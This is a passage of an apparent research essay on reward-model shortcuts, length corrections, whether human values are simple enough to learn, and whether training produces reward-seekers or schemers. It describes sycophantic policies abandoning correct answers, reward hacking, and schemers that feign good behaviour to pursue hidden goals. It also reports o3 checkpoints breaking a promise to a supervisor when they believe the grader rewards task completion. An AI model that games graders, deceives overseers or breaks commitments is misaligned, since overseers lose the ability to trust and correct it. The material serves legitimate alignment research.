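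Sycophancy did not change significantly. When a user questioned their correct answers, the policies abandoned 58%, 65% and 60% of them under the three length penalties. A length penalty might be expected to increase sycophancy because, in 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault, the responses that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

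The policies may also have moved towards features that this experiment did not measure. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had tested the same reward model on rewritten responses of equal length. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 suspicious attributes that a language model judge rated unfavourably, including a made-up quotation from a named official.

### Testing published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. One correction, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all responses and subtracts it from the rewards. On AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended prompts, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04.

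That correlation mixes responses to different prompts, whereas policy training depends on how responses to the *same* prompt compare. Suppose one prompt has answers of 50 and 70 words that both score 1 point, and another has answers of 350 and 370 words that both score 4. The reward does not vary with length within either prompt, but across all four answers it rises by about 0.01 points per word. Subtracting this trend almost eliminates the overall correlation but creates a new bias within each prompt, where the shorter answer now scores about 0.2 points higher.

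Something like this happened in the retest. For the larger Qwen-based Skywork model, the correlation within AlpacaEval prompts went from +0.07 to −0.14. When the reward models picked the best of several responses, the correction worsened the picks of two models, slightly improved those of two others and made no difference for one. The Allen Institute's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9% accuracy in picking solutions to school mathematics problems.

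Fein and colleagues' projection, which compares long and short responses to the same prompt, did better. It weakened the correlation within AlpacaEval prompts for all five models and improved the picks of four. For the fifth, the Allen Institute's model, the corrected picks won only 46.2% of comparisons with the original ones. Fein and Lamparth worked on both the projection method and the retest, and the team ran Huang and colleagues' method at a default strength without tuning it for each reward model. The comparison between the two methods is therefore less informative than the failures of each.

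The team then surveyed 30 published corrections. In five, including the two retested methods, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Evaluations of another 12 reported better policies but did not report whether other spurious features changed, so a side effect cannot be ruled out. Evaluations of the remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy improved. None of the 30 evaluations measured the confidence of the policy's responses, which a length correction is likely to affect. Most of these corrections may work well, but the published evidence is not enough to show that they do.

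### Correcting several features at once

An obvious response is to block many shortcuts together. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this with a method called PRISM. They measure length and variety of vocabulary by counting, and have GPT-4o rate responses from 0 to 10 for qualities such as sycophancy. The reward model then minimises

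average of −log σ(m − λ₁K) + λ₂ · Σ_j corr(r, φ_j)².

Here m is the preferred response's lead, and K measures how similar the two responses are in the listed features, from near 0 for very different responses to 1 for identical ones. The last term is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward r and each feature φ_j in a batch of training examples.

K requires a larger lead when the two responses have similar features, so training puts more weight on pairs whose labels the shortcuts cannot explain. This effect is small because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, which increases the influence of a pair with no lead by at most 5%. The correlation penalty works more directly, by discouraging any overall dependence on a listed feature. But a batch contains responses to many prompts, so this penalty could have the same flaw as Huang and colleagues' correction. The features GPT-4o rates also include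 helpfulness, which people usually mean to reward, so penalising a correlation with it risks overcorrection.

PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models are misled by style, it scored 71.0%, just above the best competitor's 70.1%. The rewards it gave on that benchmark were almost uncorrelated with length, tone and sycophancy. Yet on the hard pairs, in which style favours the wrong response, PRISM was right only 46.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing and the 53.0% reached by one competitor of similar size.

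Ye and colleagues tested policies by using PRISM to pick the best of eight responses and to label pairs for DPO. In both cases, the results won more comparisons than those from an ordinary reward model or two earlier corrections. They reported response length but not whether the responses had become more sycophantic or more confident, so their results don't show whether the improvement came with such a side effect.

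Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, change how much each pair counts. Before training, they use fixed rules to make edited copies of each preferred response, for example by removing headings, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. During training, they check how much these edits affect the preferred response's lead:

s = average |m − m_edited| + μ · (share of edits that reverse the preference),

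weight = max(0.1, 1 − s).

The constant μ sets the extra penalty for reversals. If removing the headings reduces a lead from 2 points to 1.4, then s is 0.6 and the pair counts for 0.4 of its normal weight.

This can strengthen the evidence against a shortcut without new labels. The shortening rule applies only when the preferred response is much longer than the other, so it leaves counterexamples to "prefer long" at full weight. If the 900 ordinary pairs in the running example fell to a weight of 0.4, the 100 counterexamples would make up 22% of the total weight instead of 10%.

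The next table gives results on RM-Bench for reward models built on two sizes of Qwen3.

| Reward model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| 4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| 8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

The gains are largest where style is misleading, as we would expect if the method reduces reliance on shortcuts. However, the smaller model rose only to chance accuracy on hard pairs.

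When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on hard pairs fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. They explain that a reward model has not yet formed its shortcuts before training, so the early weights suppress useful pairs. Recalculating the weights throughout training gave the best results but slowed training by about 12%.

DynaCF detects changes in how strongly the model relies on a shortcut, but the editing rules limit which shortcuts it can detect. Training on ties does not have this limit. Liu and colleagues also tested their reward models only on fixed benchmarks, without using the models to train a policy. Adding more features to a benchmark would not make up for the missing policy training, because Lamparth and colleagues' proof holds however many features the fixed test set measures.

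### What a convincing test would measure

A convincing test would train two policies from the same starting model, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, and compare their responses. Picking the best of several responses can substitute for training and takes less compute. Since the outcome can depend on the starting model, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models from different families.

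The test should mainly measure whether the responses improved, by a standard that does not share the reward model's biases. Factual questions with known answers meet this condition better than a language model that also favors confident prose. The test should also track features that the correction did not target, at least length, confidence and sycophancy. It should compare responses within each prompt, because a policy that became overconfident on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones might show no change in average confidence.

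Researchers should also report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction. Shrinking the scores acts like raising β, so responses may get shorter even though the reward model's relative preference for length is unchanged.

If the true reward falls, repeating the test with only part of the length term removed helps show why. If removing half of the term improves the policy but removing all of it does harm, the correction was too strong. If every amount tested does harm, length probably carried real information about quality. Length corrections estimated from data need a further check, because their effect on sycophancy may depend on whether they were fitted to human judgements or a language model's.

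Small versions of this test are affordable, since Lamparth and colleagues ran their training experiments on single rented graphics processors. But even a thorough test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures.

None of these measurements would show whether simplicity determines which shortcut replaces a blocked one. To test this, researchers could measure how easily each untargeted feature can be extracted from the base model before they train the reward model, then block length and retrain. If simplicity does determine the replacement, the new reward model should rely more on the features that were easiest to extract, even when harder ones predict the labels better.

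## Whether human values are simple enough to be found

The running example used an invented figure of 500 bits for the length of a description of "prefer accurate", and much of the example depended on that figure. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe human values as a whole. If it takes billions, a learner that favours short rules will learn something else, unless pretraining or the data compensate for that length.

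### Values with a long description

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known pessimistic argument. Its first premise is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so no short list of principles generates them. Its second is that they are fragile, so leaving out one part can ruin the whole. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialing a friend's phone number with one wrong digit, which reaches a stranger rather than someone similar to your friend.

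In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks boredom. Such a mind might repeat one highly optimised experience forever. He also imagines a mind that values the feelings of discovery and love but not actual discovery or love, so it feels that it has made discoveries without making any. He concludes that a future shaped by almost the right values could contain almost nothing of worth.

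Simplicity bias would explain such omissions. Suppose a rule covers everything people value except novelty, and adding novelty makes the rule 200 bits longer. When a pair depends on novelty, the shorter rule confidently predicts the wrong label, so encoding the correct one takes about 4.3 bits, compared with 0.07 under the longer rule. Adding novelty therefore reduces the total description length only after about 47 such pairs. If only one pair in 10,000 depends on novelty, that takes about 470,000 pairs. Omitting a value that rarely decides between two chatbot answers thus adds few bits, however much that value would matter in a system with great power.

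The argument is narrower than people often take it to be. Yudkowsky's definition, in an article also titled *Complexity of value*, concerns an AI system that must act well without any further data from people. He says no solution is both simple and "non-meta", which leaves room for a simple method of finding out what people value. A reward model does get data from people, and it starts from a network already trained on a great deal of text about them.

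### A short pointer to a long description

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, developed this reply in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain all the facts about their values, but extracting the values would take a complicated extra rule that specifies where to look. Finding the trees in a molecular simulation of a forest would also take such a rule. Yet neural networks trained only to predict often represent trees very simply, with a single neuron or one direction in their internal states.

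Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no difference to a distant observer, because noise in the air wipes out their influence. A predictor with limited capacity benefits from keeping the summary and discarding the rest.

Wentworth then argues that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that values belong to it much as branching patterns belong to trees. A network trained to predict the human world should therefore represent values simply, and a reward model built on that network could use this representation. Pointing to the values might take only a few hundred bits, even if describing them would take billions. He put the chance that predictive systems end up with such a simple representation at about 70%.

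The step from people to their values looks weakest. "Pain", "promise" and "friend" may all be natural abstractions even if the rates at which people trade them off are not. Knowing that people value both kindness and honesty lets an observer predict a lot about them, while knowing exactly how much kindness they would give up for a bit more honesty adds rather little. Wentworth has since put a 10% to 20% probability on Yudkowsky being right that natural abstraction fails, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. His programme spent most of 2023 and 2024 on "natural latents", a mathematical treatment of such abstractions, according to its 2025 update, *The Plan*.

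Wentworth was far more doubtful that training would make use of the representation. He gave this only a 10% to 20% chance even if the representation exists, which brings the whole path to about 10%, and perhaps half that in the long term. Any data about what people want is a proxy. It has to be good enough for the network to learn that human values predict the labels, but too noisy for it to learn how the annotators actually produced them. Wentworth warned that this window may not exist. It is the same window in which "prefer accurate" had a shorter total description than both length and the annotator model.

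He also expected most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data would expose the difference. Developers could try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, but this selects for apparent good behavior and would not detect a system that only seemed to behave well.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and could do so openly when asked. He concluded that specifying human values is easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested. They had maintained that the hard part is getting a system to *care* about the values it understands, and Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares.

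A reward model does not need to have values of its own, because developers only use its score. But its training still has to select the representation of what is good over those of tone, popularity and much else. Barnett's evidence therefore supports Wentworth's 70% much more than his 10% to 20%. It also uses the judgement of ordinary people as its standard, which is lower than what those people might conclude after long reflection.

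### Telling wants from mistakes

A network that predicted human behaviour perfectly might still not reveal which behaviour expresses values and which is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which records what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

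p(R) = π.

Suppose Ann can work or scroll through her phone. She works when the phone is in another room and scrolls when it is beside her. All five explanations in the table predict this behavior.

| Explanation | How Ann chooses | What she values | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Takes the better option, but always scrolls when the phone is near | Working 1, scrolling 0 | Move the phone |
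| Fully rational | Takes the better option | 1 for what she does in each situation, 0 for the alternative | Leave things as they are |
| Fully anti-rational | Takes the worse option | −1 for what she does in each situation, 0 for the alternative | Make her do the opposite |
| Indifferent | Follows fixed habits | Everything 0 | Nothing helps or harms her |
| Intended, with signs reversed | Takes the worse option, but always scrolls when the phone is near | Working −1, scrolling 0 | Keep the phone beside her |

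Watching Ann for longer would not separate them. One might hope that the intended explanation is the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate ones are about as simple as any explanation can be. Running p on R produces the policy, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁.

A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs (fully rational, fully anti-rational and indifferent), so

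K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂.

These explanations are therefore at most c₁ + c₂ bits longer than the shortest possible one, and both constants are small in any reasonable programming language. Reversing the signs of the intended pair adds only a few bits, but a system that maximised the reversed reward would work against Ann.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record what counts as a bias. For example, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The evidence for this conjecture is weaker. If people do have goals and regular failings, describing those might be the most compact way to predict what they do, even if the description is long. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the intended one.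 But a difference of a few bits would be an unreliable basis for choosing someone's values, since a change of programming language could reverse it.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. The indifferent pair still counts as simple when running time is measured as well as length, since it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex rules out the standard degenerate pairs, but still allows a pair that treats Ann as indifferent in half of all situations and fully rational in the other half.

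An observer could ask Ann what she wants, and she may say that she would rather be working, but speaking is also behaviour. The anti-rational reading is that she says whatever serves her worst, and the indifferent reading is that the sentence is a habit. Her words count as evidence only if we assume that people usually report what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative*, because no observation can supply it. They infer that people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's mistakes. Even if we assume that people usually report what they want, stated preferences are unstable, since the order of the questions can change what people say they value.

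Reward modelling uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which already includes the normative assumption that annotators choose the better response more often than the worse one. This rules out reading annotators as anti-rational or indifferent, but not as fully rational. On the fully rational reading, an annotator who always falls for a confident tone must value confidence.

In their theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so every explanation must reproduce every mistake. The theorem does not cover a reward model trained on a limited number of labels, where simplicity can help because the model can treat complicated mistakes as noise.

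The extra assumption may itself be short. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong describes a program that searches an agent's code for a part that scores histories, a part that chooses actions by those scores, and a guarantee that the two together produce the agent's behaviour. If the program finds all three, it returns the scoring part, which may be far longer than the program. Like Wentworth's pointer, the program replaces a long description of values with a shorter instruction for finding them. It would find no such parts in a human brain, and nobody has yet written a version that works on people.

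### What is good and what people would approve

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask which of two rules a network would learn if both fitted every label. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predictor has to represent this somehow to forecast the images correctly.

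The developers add a "reporter", which answers questions from the predictor's internal state. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. The *direct translator* fits this training data by finding what the predictor represents about the diamond and putting it into human terms. The *human simulator* also fits, by working out what a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters give different answers only where people would be fooled. If the labels contain human mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does.

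In a reward model, the corresponding rules are "what is good" and "what the annotator would approve". The parallel is close for a persuasive but false answer about a drug, because the network may represent that the drug doesn't work while the annotator believes that it does. It is looser for values, because a network can represent whether the drug works without representing any fact about how much comfort would justify a loss of candour. Christiano and colleagues consider only clear questions about the world and set aside the incoherence of human values.

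Better labels help up to a point. If a person secretly stages the tampering and then labels the video, a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer will no longer match the label. A reporter that simulates the best investigation any person could carry out still will, and it fails only on tricks beyond human understanding. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty, or regulariser, that would make training prefer the translator. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, where they worked, adds the last row of the table.

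| Penalise a reporter for | Why this might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The translator needs a dictionary, the simulator a whole model of a person | With a large enough predictor, the dictionary is longer than the model of a person |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning | Working out a person's beliefs may be quick in the training scenes, and translation slow |
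| Using late stages of the prediction | The simulator needs the finished video, the translator only the events behind it | It may be clear that nobody will notice a theft before it is clear whether one will happen |
| Working with many predictors | A dictionary fits only one predictor | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistency between scenes | The simulator reports tampering only where people could see it | A more elaborate simulator can keep its stories consistent |
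| Predictable answers | The translator's answers vary with hidden events | A simulator can use the predictor's state as a random number to choose among stories that fit the video |

These counterexamples show only that each penalty could fail. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so one conceivable failure was enough to reject a proposal. They still considered penalties on computing time promising, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

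Complexity is probably the most relevant row for current reward models, but the penalty is weaker when the reward model is built on a language model. The penalty depends on the simulator having to include a whole model of a person. A language model trained on human writing already contains a good model of what people would say and believe, so the simulator also needs only a short pointer. Simplicity then gives neither rule a clear advantage, and the annotators' errors favour approval.

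### Learners with similar limits

People also acquire their values with limited minds and from limited experience. A child learns to be kind from a modest number of examples, corrections and stories. So a learner that prefers simple rules must be able to acquire human values, and a network with a similar bias might generalise from examples of kindness much as a child does. The genome also limits how much of the process can be inborn. It holds about 6 billion bits, compared with 128 billion in the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits each.

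Evolution offers some support for the idea that human values are simple enough to be found. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that no brain represented the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, so evolution could not have built creatures that pursued genetic fitness directly. It instead produced creatures that wanted food, company and status, which a brain can represent. But the same history counts against the argument. Selection favoured genetic fitness, and the creatures it produced wanted easier proxies for it, just as a network under simplicity bias may learn length in place of accuracy.

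The resemblance between the learners is also limited. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested tended to score the longer of two answers higher, while people tended to prefer the shorter. Christian and colleagues found that networks as similar as Llama and Gemma can lead to reward models with different values, so a network and a child probably generalise differently too. A child also feels pain, depends on other people and lives with the results of its own choices, whereas a reward model is trained on pairs of texts.

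Networks may still arrive at human-like judgements by learning from human writing, even if their learning biases differ from those of humans. They would then learn what people write about values more reliably than how people behave when nobody is writing it down.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a much worse result. According to the summary in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, they think training produces a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn reward, and that these drives lead to catastrophe when the system becomes more powerful or meets unfamiliar inputs. The essay accepts that the concern has force but finds it less worrying than they do, especially for systems of intermediate capability. Reward models have a mild version of such drives when they score text higher for resembling a particular language model's style, which no annotator meant to reward.

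A close resemblance would also have a drawback. A network that shared its annotators' bias toward confident claims would learn that bias along with their values, and nobody would notice because the network and the annotators would always agree.

### One score for people who disagree

All these arguments leave out the fact that people disagree about values. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study how such disagreement affects reward models. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. They prove that a reward model trained on labels with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of being preferred to the others.

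Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their novel is any good, and it can give a blunt, tactful or flattering answer. From best to worst, 60% of annotators rank the answers blunt, tactful, flattering, and the other 40% rank them tactful, flattering, blunt.

| Answer | Beats blunt | Beats tactful | Beats flattering | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
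| Tactful | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Flattering | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The tactful answer gets the highest score, although a majority prefers the blunt one to each alternative. To see why, set the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero, which gives for each response *a*

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b).

The scores must reproduce each response's average win rate, even if their predictions for individual pairs are wrong. These scores predict that the tactful answer beats the blunt one 58% of the time, but the actual rate is 40%.

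The blunt answer would have won if nobody had compared the flattering one with the others, so the ranking of two responses depends on which others the annotators saw. This also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretend to rank the tactful answer last, its average falls from 70% to 40%, and the blunt answer comes first.

Borda count can fail to pick an option that wins every head-to-head contest, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats as a known defect. Here the result seems a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks the tactful answer last. The more serious problem is that comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants that could mention Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families pay for college. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes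 and lose 1 point of benefit from the distraction, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grants adds 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the labels oppose it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. But if disagreement affects every response in the same random way, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit.

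Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. They then trained a model to output a range of scores for each response and judged responses by the bottom of the range. This reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

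The theorem assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each response any score. A real network has to generalise, so simplicity bias also affects whose preferences it learns. If a minority objects to a response for subtle reasons that depend on the prompt, the network may fail to learn the objection even where the objection would have changed the average.

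### Politeness, unwelcome honesty and promises

Nearly all of these arguments imply that politeness should be easy to learn. It appears in most conversations, pretrained models represent it well, and annotators are seldom wrong to approve of a polite answer. Rewarding approval would give almost the same scores as rewarding actual courtesy. Yudkowsky's argument implies trouble only in the rare cases where politeness is out of place, such as an urgent warning. Where cultures differ over what is polite, Borda count would favor a style that does fairly well with most annotators, even if few of them like it best.

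The arguments make different predictions when an honest answer is unwelcome. Suppose a user asks about a business plan that will clearly fail. In Wentworth's scenario, training produces a reward for telling the user so, provided that the labels are noisy enough to hide the annotators' taste for encouragement. Christiano and colleagues' argument suggests a reward for whatever the annotator would approve, which might be encouragement. On Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, labels that favour encouragement could reflect a value or a weakness, and we can't tell which without a further assumption. A network with human-like limits might share the weakness. The existing evidence leans towards a reward for approval, since the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested often favoured users' wrong suggestions.

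Promises are harder still. Most people think you should keep a promise unless the other person releases you from it, keeping it would cause serious harm, or the promise was obtained by fraud. Each exception makes the value longer to describe but decides few of the comparisons used to train a reward model. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, the reward model will therefore learn "keep promises" and lose some of the exceptions. If Wentworth's is right, it will learn the rule and its exceptions together, because the pretrained model has already learned from novels, court cases and advice columns when people excuse a broken promise. Simulating approval would work about as well as long as the annotators know all the facts, but would fail when a plausible excuse is false. Where people disagree about how much harm justifies breaking a promise, a reward model that gives a single score will learn a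 threshold that depends partly on which cases the developers happened to include.

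## Whether training favours pursuing the reward itself

A policy can earn high reward without learning what the reward was for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it pursues the wrong goal there. The reward was correct on every training level, so a perfect reward model would have produced the same agent.

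Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem on a larger scale. They trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training pipelines, and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features drove how the agents' behaviour generalised. This resembles the effect of extractability in language models, though a salient feature does not necessarily have a short description.

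The CoinRun agent could learn to pursue the coin or a proxy for it. A language model has a third option, because it may know that something is scoring its answers. It can work out what the grader will score highly and do that, much as the human simulator reports what a person would believe. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and counts reward models, automated tests and monitors as graders.

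Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a well-known game-playing agent that hacked its reward by spinning its boat in circles, but could not have been seeking reward because it had no concept of it. A coding model that decides not to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward, but it is not hacking, since it behaves exactly as the developers wanted.

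### How much a simple aim could save

Human values take a long time to describe, while "get reward" is short and works on every training task. If training favours simple policies, it might produce a model that pursues reward. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines arguments of this kind, focusing on schemers, which are models that perform well in training as a means to some goal beyond it, such as gaining power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training could settle on whichever is simplest. "Get reward" is a single goal, so even if it is simpler than human values, a schemer's goal might be simpler still.

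Carlsmith doubts that the differences in simplicity are large. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes at most a million parameters, so leaving honesty out of the model's goals would save at most a millionth of its capacity.

The saving from a simpler goal is even smaller than that, because a reward-seeker or a schemer also has to understand honesty to predict what its grader will reward. Once a model has the concept, making it a goal may take only a pointer to it, as in Wentworth's argument about human values. If a model had 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, an efficient code could identify each with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the simplest possible goal would save about 50 parameters.

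Pointers to complex concepts might be longer than pointers to simple ones. Carlsmith imagines a database in which "pleasure" is entry 15 and "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect beauty, is entry 125,355. Writing the first number takes 4 bits and the second takes 17. But nobody knows whether networks store concepts in a similar way, or whether a concept that is complex to represent is also complex to point at.

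How much 50 bits matters depends on how simplicity affects training. If a simpler goal helps only because it frees parameters for other uses, 50 out of a trillion is negligible. But if training samples from a prior in which each extra bit halves a function's probability, 50 bits make a goal about 10^15 times less likely. Carlsmith distinguishes these two routes and finds the first more compelling, though he had not looked closely at the evidence for the second, which includes the Boolean experiments of Mingard and colleagues. Those experiments measured whole input-output functions in small networks, however, so they provide little evidence about how strongly training penalises a pointer inside a language model.

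He also complains that people who make simplicity arguments rarely define simplicity. It can mean the length of a program that reproduces what the network does, or the number of parameters the network uses to do it. Some people call a hypothesis simple when they already consider it likely, which makes the argument circular.

If training very strongly favoured simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the easiest goal to point at, then training a model to get gold coins should also give it the goal of maximising hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. One could avoid them by supposing that concepts which matter during training become easier to adopt as goals, but he points out that this would make the intended goal and "get reward" easier to adopt, as well as a schemer's goal.

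A bias useful for learning facts may not extend to goals for another reason. Simple hypotheses about the world are often true, which may be why a learner with a simplicity bias does well. A simple goal lacks this advantage because no goal is true in that sense, unless some strong form of moral realism is correct.

### The extra work of pleasing a grader

A schemer has to reason from its distant goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and keep checking whether the time has come to act on that goal. Carlsmith compares the computation needed for that initial reasoning with the parameters saved by having a simpler goal. If a network can perform 10,000 steps in sequence and the reasoning takes ten, it uses 0.1% of the available computation. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably matters more, but that both effects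 could easily be negligible beside other influences, such as when training stops.

This estimate does not apply directly to a model that pursues reward for its own sake, since that model can skip the reasoning about distant goals. It still has to infer what the grader will reward, whereas a model that aims only to write working code can start on the code. That inference may be wasted effort on easy tasks, but when the instructions are unclear or the tests are flawed, it could raise the model's score enough to outweigh the extra reasoning.

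Carlsmith also compares a brick-stacker who loves the work with one who does it only for money. The first may do better, because years of interest in bricks produce tastes and habits that general reasoning about pay does not. Similarly, a policy with many specific habits that suit its tasks could outperform one that works everything out from a single aim. Carlsmith calls this speculative and gives it little weight. But it does show that the simplicity argument relies on the assumption that a model's goal is a separate part, which training can swap without changing anything else.

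### Counting the possible goals

A related argument, which does not rely on simplicity, is that far more goals would lead a model to scheme than to behave well for the right reasons, and that all of them can earn high reward in training. If training picks more or less at random among models that score well, it will probably pick a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit. Among the functions that fit a training set, those that fail on new examples vastly outnumber those that succeed. Counting functions would therefore have suggested that the seven-input networks would fail on new examples, but they predicted simple targets well because training favours some functions over others.

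Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings instead of functions. Simple functions take up more of parameter space, so counting parameter settings correctly predicts that networks generalise. This defends counting as a method, but it doesn't support the conclusion about schemers unless someone estimates how many parameter settings produce schemers and how many produce models with the intended goal. Nobody has done this for a large language model.

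Another weakness of the comparison with overfitting is that a reward-seeker or a schemer would do well on new examples from the training distribution, as the CoinRun agent did on new levels with the coin in its usual place. They are therefore more like shortcuts, which networks often learn, than like overfitting. Belrose and Pope's reply refutes the claim that a larger number of possible goals makes scheming likely, but the success of neural networks on ordinary test data is not evidence that they learn the intended goal.

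Carlsmith relies on a weaker version, which he calls the *hazy* counting argument. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so without a further argument the possibility deserves substantial weight. He describes this as a move towards agnosticism. The hazy argument withstands the overfitting objection better than the strict version because it does not assume that training picks at random, but it gives no way to calculate a probability.

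### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed models' beliefs about what the grader rewards and checked whether their behaviour changed. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, that described a grader's preferences, and fine-tuned the models on them. The documents never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the models could not copy the behaviour.

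Their first attempts gave ambiguous results. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style might infer that users liked it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. The team therefore trained two copies of each model. One read that the grader preferred style *f* and users preferred the alternative, and the other read the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

logit(rate of *f* when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate of *f* when users prefer it),

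where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)]. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logit keeps the measure from levelling off when a model already uses one style nearly all the time.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the intended target, but the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader over users in three of four test settings. The original model already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its new target least well.

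They then applied the method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they fine-tuned 36 copies, covering three coding styles and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the others. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it is unlikely that they had merely become more responsive to authorities in general. The shift towards the grader was clear on short Python problems but mixed on longer coding exercises.

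Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
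| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

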